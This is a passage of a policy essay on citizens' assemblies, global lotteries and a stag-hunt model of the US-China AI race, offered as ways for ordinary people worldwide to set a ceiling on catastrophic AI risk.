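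No developer would have to comply, but Frazier expects that few would give up such profitable business, and that companies and other large buyers would come to want models that meet the same standard. He is probably right about ordinary office software, where a government standard often becomes everyone's standard. But a developer with plenty of private customers could still refuse, and the most reckless developers might be the first to do so.

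The larger weakness is that the rule would apply only to what a developer sells to the government. Frazier says companies could still offer models trained to other standards. A developer could therefore supply federal offices with a well-behaved model while training a far more dangerous one for other customers or its own research. A model used only inside the company needs no contract, yet it could still escape or help someone build a weapon.

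Offering three constitutions also weakens the council's control. If two were strict and one permissive, every developer could choose the permissive one, even if most members liked it least. And a constitution only describes how a model should behave. Even a better description wouldn't show how likely a model is to depart from it, though Frazier considers these documents very effective and cites Anthropic's recent models as evidence.

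Responsibility would be hard to assign if an approved model caused a catastrophe. The developer could say that it had followed an official constitution. The council's members might have finished their terms, CAISI would have analysed the constitution without selecting it, and the agency that bought the model would have followed the procurement rules.

The council might also face a constitutional challenge. Under the US Constitution, the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint anyone who holds a continuing federal office with significant authority. Council members would be chosen by lottery instead, so a developer that lost a contract could argue that the council's decisions were void. The government could avoid much of this problem by treating the council's choices as advice that a cabinet secretary adopts by signing. That would also give Congress and the public one person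 to hold responsible.

The idea would be more useful for catastrophic risk if the members set a risk ceiling and inspection rules along with the constitutions. The government could then buy only from developers that kept every model they trained, including those for internal use, within the ceiling. Federal contractors already accept some duties that cover their whole business, such as rules on employing disabled people. Congress should put the requirement in a statute, because a later president could easily cancel a procurement rule that rests on an executive order. A developer that earned enough elsewhere could still refuse the contracts and exceed the ceiling. To prevent that, Congress would have to pass a law that applied to developers whether or not they sold to the government.

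## Including people in other countries

If Congress held American AI developers to a risk ceiling chosen by a national citizens' assembly, people in Brazil or Indonesia would have had no chance of a seat in the assembly and no vote in electing the politicians who passed the law. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a similar complaint on behalf of states when he opened the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, saying that most nations "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures". Chagas (2026) quotes him in *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit* and adds that the Dialogue mainly reaches organisations with the means to take part in international meetings, and doesn't naturally reach poor families in Albuquerque who learn about technology at the public library.

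Whether foreigners have a moral claim to a say is a separate question from how to give them one. The most direct way to include them is to open the lottery to the whole world, which campaigners tried in 2021 for a climate assembly.

### A lottery for the whole world

The Global Assembly on climate had 100 members. There is no worldwide register of addresses, so the organisers first picked 100 places on the map by lottery, giving more populated regions a higher chance of selection. A local organisation near each place then approached people in the area and found a few who were willing to serve. A second lottery chose one person from each place, so that the group matched the world's population on traits such as sex, age and education. The organisers call the result a snapshot of the world's population.

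Local recruiters can reach people who have no postal address or can't read an invitation letter. But they decide whom to approach, and a charity doing the recruiting may turn first to people it already knows. A recruiter with strong opinions about AI risk could bias the selection without meaning to.

A draw of this kind today would give India about 18 seats, China 17 and the United States 4. The margin of error would be the same 10 points or so as for a national assembly of 100, because it depends on the number of members and hardly at all on population size. But the sample would be too small to measure opinion in any one country. The margin for the 18 Indian members would be about 23 points, and a country of five million people would have about a 94% chance of getting no seat at all. If such an assembly voted 70 to 30 to accept an AI risk, the vote would be good evidence of what people worldwide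 think, but it would provide almost no evidence of opinion in a country like Norway.

The members met online for 68 hours between 7 October and 18 December 2021, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*. That is 20 hours more than a national assembly would get from four full weekends. Some of the extra time went on interpretation, which most members needed, often from someone at the organisation that had recruited them. A group that has to wait for a translation after every remark may get through only half as much. Interpreters can also soften or shorten what a member says, and on AI risk they would have to find words for ideas such as loss of control in languages where people have rarely discussed them.

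Only two of the Global Assembly's 100 members dropped out, compared with 29 of the 500 in South Korea's nuclear poll. Keeping them took a lot of labour, however. The assembly's facilitation guide mentions a support team of more than 50 people, or one for every two members. At that ratio, an assembly of 1,000, which would show the views of large countries much better, would need about 500 staff. People Powered's *Evaluation of the Global Assembly* praises the project's inclusiveness but also lists logistical difficulties.

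A committee of advisers, rather than the members, chose the question, which was how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". In October, the month the members started, Guterres told the organisers that they were helping to send the message that people everywhere wanted ambitious climate action. He may have been right about what people wanted, but he was a supporter of the assembly and had announced its message before the members had agreed on one. An assembly on AI risk would lose a good deal of credibility if, in its first month, a UN official welcomed its call for a slowdown.

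Members presented their declaration at COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow, on 1 November, almost seven weeks before the assembly ended. Bürgerrat's *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021) reports that the declaration called for the world to uphold the Paris Agreement by limiting warming to 1.5°C. Governments had already signed that agreement, but no treaty sets a tolerable level of catastrophic risk from AI, so members of an AI assembly couldn't simply call on governments to keep an existing commitment.

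Civil society groups led the project, and the negotiators in Glasgow did not have to respond to it. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023), an evaluation by Nicole Curato and colleagues, describes the project's aim as setting a precedent for bringing ordinary people into international negotiations. The project had some success by that standard, since in September 2024 campaigners launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in New York with the backing of Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others.

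Anyone could also use the organisers' toolkit to hold a community assembly in a workplace, school or place of worship, and according to Participedia, the results fed into the final report. These meetings let many more people learn about the subject, but they can't show how much risk the world would accept because the participants weren't chosen by lottery.

### Landemore's three tiers

In 2023, Landemore and colleagues proposed a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. By August 2026, Landemore doubted there was time to start that way. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes three tiers that work at different speeds.

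The first of three tiers is a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google's Gemini and Meta AI have similar numbers. The chatbots would ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and could correct or replace what the models had written. The third tier consists of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and ends in a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. If AI develops as fast as some people fear, the first draft would be ready even if the later tiers were not finished.

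Parts of this are clearly feasible. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week in 2025, and Meta's forum on cyberbullying in 2022 had nearly 6,500 participants from 32 countries. But interviewing people about how they use a product is much easier than finding out whether they would accept a chance of extinction.

Landemore concedes that the first tier would be unrepresentative. Even a billion users are only about an eighth of humanity, and people without internet access would be left out. OpenAI, Google and Meta don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the consultation would miss about a sixth of the world's people unless Chinese companies joined in. Landemore appeals to technology leaders in China to take part.

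She answers the charge of exclusion by saying that early democratic constitutions left out women, and later generations kept the constitutions and corrected the fault. This argument is persuasive for a document about what AI is for. It doesn't work for permission to take an extinction risk, because there might be no later generation to correct the fault. A rough first draft can safely set prohibitions for developers until a better process replaces it, but it shouldn't grant them permissions.

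Landemore also admits that AI models are not neutral. The Economist compared 25 models with people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Some were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. Models also tend to understate moral differences between cultures, so a worldwide draft might reflect one narrow culture. Landemore suggests reporting results by region, to show where people disagree, and having several models debate, to leave a record of the positions they dropped. She accepts that a few companies would still control all the models.

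The main reason not to use the first tier to set a risk ceiling is that AI companies would control it. Landemore suggests that the heads of these companies may now be best placed to run a global deliberation, which she calls a "strange but real option." She wants the UN to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't keep control of a process they started. But by then, hundreds of millions of people would have discussed the subject with a persuasive chatbot whose maker has a stake in the answer.

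The finished constitution wouldn't be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. She acknowledges that states violate the Declaration daily. It also took decades to gain influence, which is far too slow for the danger Amodei described. In September 2026 he feared that a dangerous swarm of AI agents was six to twelve months away.

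### The race as a stag hunt

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang give a global assembly a different purpose, to help rivals trust each other enough to slow down. They describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The main argument American companies and officials make against binding rules is that China would win, so an agreement between the two governments to slow down would weaken the case for racing at home.

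Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a parable by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter leaves only if he expects somebody else to leave first.

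The difference is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that a government scores the outcomes for itself like this:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

If the government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals 2 + *p*, so slowing down is the better choice when *p* is more than two thirds. Someone who raised the government's estimate of *p* from 50% to 80% would change its decision without threatening it.

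Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the government thinks the winner will dominate the world. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the government does better by racing however sure it is that its rival will hold back. Even if racing alone were worth only 3.5, the government would need to be more than 80% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

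The argument therefore depends on how much governments think a lead is worth. Landemore and Tang say that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that shared the worried forecasters' estimate of a 20% risk of disaster would probably agree, but one that believed the sceptics' 0.12% could reasonably prefer the lead. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, says he hears the American president saying that only beating China matters, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. If that accurately describes American policy, Washington is pursuing a lead rather than cooperation.

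A slowdown is also less reliable when it depends on more companies. If a company has five rivals, and each has an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five will is only about 59%. With the scores in the table, the company would race. This conclusion is too pessimistic if one small company can't spoil a slowdown by itself, but it shows why an agreement among companies to slow down needs close monitoring.

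Landemore and Tang say assurance requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. They want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments.

Most ordinary citizens have never worked for an AI developer and don't hope to, so they could be independent in a way that few AI experts are. But they can't tell by looking at a data centre whether a company is secretly training a stronger model. They would have to appoint inspectors, whom each government would then have to trust. Inspectors from countries with no frontier developers might reassure the US and China just as well without an assembly. An assembly would be more useful for deciding what the inspectors should look for, because each of the two governments will suspect that a limit chosen by the other is designed to hold it back.

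The inspectors would also need something to measure. In *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI, although he still prefers "pacing" to a pause. If he is right, inspectors couldn't tell whether each side was keeping to the agreed pace. They could more easily count large training runs or the months between them, but these measures are imperfect because a better method can produce a stronger model with the same computing power.

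### Whether Washington and Beijing would listen

In the week Landemore and Tang's essay appeared, President Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said rapid progress was no reason to restrict AI with new structures of global governance. Reporter.gr adds that many analysts expect a global standards body to have little effect without American and Chinese support, and that most of the countries asking for one use AI rather than build it.

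China has been more welcoming to global AI governance, at least when it is the host. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes a July 2026 conference in Shanghai that Xi Jinping opened in person, with a high-level meeting on global AI governance attended by representatives from dozens of countries. But a government that wants a leading part in writing the rules has little obvious reason to take instructions from an assembly of randomly selected citizens.

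Landemore replies that a state that refused to cooperate could lose access to joint safety research, favourable deals on chips and computing power, and diplomatic credibility. This threat might work on a European country that depends on others for chips. It is weak against the countries that most need restraining, because they are the ones most able to withhold these benefits from others. United States companies, for example, design most of the chips and own much of the computing power.

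A global verdict might have more influence through domestic politics. The Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% of Americans thought slower AI development would be good suggests that some members of Congress could use the verdict to support their case. If told that China will never agree, they could point out that 17 randomly chosen Chinese people and 4 Americans had agreed on a risk ceiling. This would be some evidence of Chinese citizens' views, but little evidence of their government's. Opponents would reply that the Chinese members outnumbered the Americans four to one and may have said what their government wanted.

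### Members who can't speak freely

That suspicion is a serious problem for any global lottery. Workers from China took part in the climate assembly, and Bürgerrat lists them among the people who read out the assembly's declaration in Glasgow. But the declaration supported an agreement that China had already signed. A Chinese member who voted to halt a Chinese company's training run might be obstructing a project her government considers vital. Even if nobody threatened her, she might vote the way she thought officials wanted.

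Suppose that 83 members from elsewhere vote 42 to 41 against accepting a risk, but all 17 Chinese members vote in favour because they are afraid not to. The assembly then accepts the risk by 58 votes to 42. A secret ballot and publishing only the worldwide totals would both help, but withholding the national figures would also hide the pattern that reveals pressure. Neither measure would do much to protect members during the discussions, when the local organisation, the interpreter and perhaps the police know who they are.

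Leaving out citizens of countries where people can't speak safely would be worse, because they face the same danger and have even less say in what their governments do about it. The organisers could instead publish the result with and without these members. If the verdict is the same both ways, pressure probably didn't decide it. If it differs, the organisers should report that the assembly reached no reliable answer. A threshold of 75% would also make it harder for one government to get a risk accepted by pressuring its citizens, though easier for it to block acceptance.

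Companies and democratic governments can also put pressure on members. A member whose country depends on American loans or a technology company's investment could worry about the consequences of her vote, and so could her government.

### Keeping up with AI

The climate assembly needed 11 weeks for its sessions, plus time to find 100 local organisations and recruit members, which is slow for decisions about AI. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of lottery-based government, claims that panels can match the pace of technological change because they can reconvene quickly. That is plausible for a standing panel whose members already know the subject. The essay also cites the roughly 2,000 citizens who have served on European Citizens' Panels as proof that people can deliberate across borders. But the EU has staff, interpreters and a budget for this work, and those panels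 didn't have to respond to emergencies.

A global assembly could avoid much of this problem by setting limits in advance, as *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends for emergencies. It could choose a risk ceiling every few years and leave inspectors to apply it to each model. Landemore's chatbot consultation would be quicker, but speed is most valuable in an emergency, when consulting hundreds of millions of people would be no use.

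Even setting up the assembly has taken longer than its supporters hoped. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, wrote that the permanent Global Citizens' Assembly would begin with climate and turn to AI in early 2026, but it doesn't seem to have done so by that autumn. Patel directs the assembly and Wilson runs the Iswe Foundation, which is helping to set it up, so they were well placed to know the plan.

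### Five options and the Citizens' Track

In 2024, a study by Connected by Data, Iswe and another group, Kiito, set out five ways to include people in other countries, one of which was a global assembly. Citizens could review AI summits and scientific reports. An independent global assembly could deliberate on AI. Local groups could hold a series of dialogues around the world. Organisers could use technology to collect and combine large numbers of opinions, as in Landemore's first tier. Finally, organisers of existing deliberative processes on other subjects could add AI to their agendas.

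Adding AI to the agenda of an assembly on another topic, such as climate or health, would be cheapest, but members would have a few hours at most to discuss the risk of extinction. Reviewing a summit would give citizens something definite to judge, such as whether governments' promises would keep the risk below a stated ceiling. But the review would come after the negotiations, when governments are least willing to reopen them.

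Dialogues in many countries would suit a vote on risk if they all chose their members by proper lottery and used the same briefing and ballot. Thirty national assemblies of 100 members could show that the median member would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year in one country and only 1 in a million in another. One global assembly of 100 can't show this. Each government would also find a verdict from its own citizens harder to dismiss than one from strangers. Diplomats would then discuss the differences between countries, and a global assembly could propose how to settle them. This arrangement is close to Landemore's third tier and would take years.

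Patel and Wilson list the study's four recommendations: connecting citizens' deliberations to institutions, paying for deliberation on a large scale, building the means to learn from it, and working with social movements. The first, which the organisers call "docking", matters most for a verdict on risk. The climate assembly delivered its declaration to a summit that had no procedure for receiving it.

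The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign for such a procedure. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) records a March 2026 meeting that planned the track as a link between the UN Dialogue and public deliberations already under way in different countries. In May, the organisers asked the UN for a standing track. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) argues that people across the world share many hopes and fears about AI. This is true at a general level, but the Americans and Indians in Meta's forum on wearable devices disagreed about who should make the rules, and may disagree about catastrophic risk too.

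The UN Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The campaigners launched the Citizens' Track at a roundtable in Geneva on the second day (Connected by Data, 2026). The next day they held a workshop at the UN's offices to plan how to link it to later Dialogues and to the 2027 AI summit in Geneva (Davies, 2026, *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance*). The co-chairs' summary encouraged "multistakeholder engagement", which usually means consulting companies, charities and universities. Consulting these organisations does not necessarily show what a randomly chosen person in Lagos, for example, thinks.

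In a white paper, the Citizens' Track on AI asks leaders to create "docking points" where they would hear and consider the results of public deliberation. It asks funders to support both community and transnational assemblies. It also claims that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock", which is far more than the climate assembly achieved in Glasgow. The campaign wants citizens to have a regular hearing but hasn't asked for a veto, so diplomats would have to consider a risk ceiling without being obliged to adopt it.

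By early September 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI had about 30 supporting organisations and was designing a toolkit for community assemblies, with workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington. Connected by Data was its temporary secretariat. In November the UN Dialogue's new co-chairs were preparing for a second meeting. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) urges them to use the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI as a guide. The same panel could brief a global assembly, so its organisers wouldn't have to choose all the experts themselves. If the campaigners get their docking point in time for the 2027 summit, they could ask governments to agree in advance to say whether they will keep AI developers on their territory under the ceiling that the assembly's members choose, and if not, why not.
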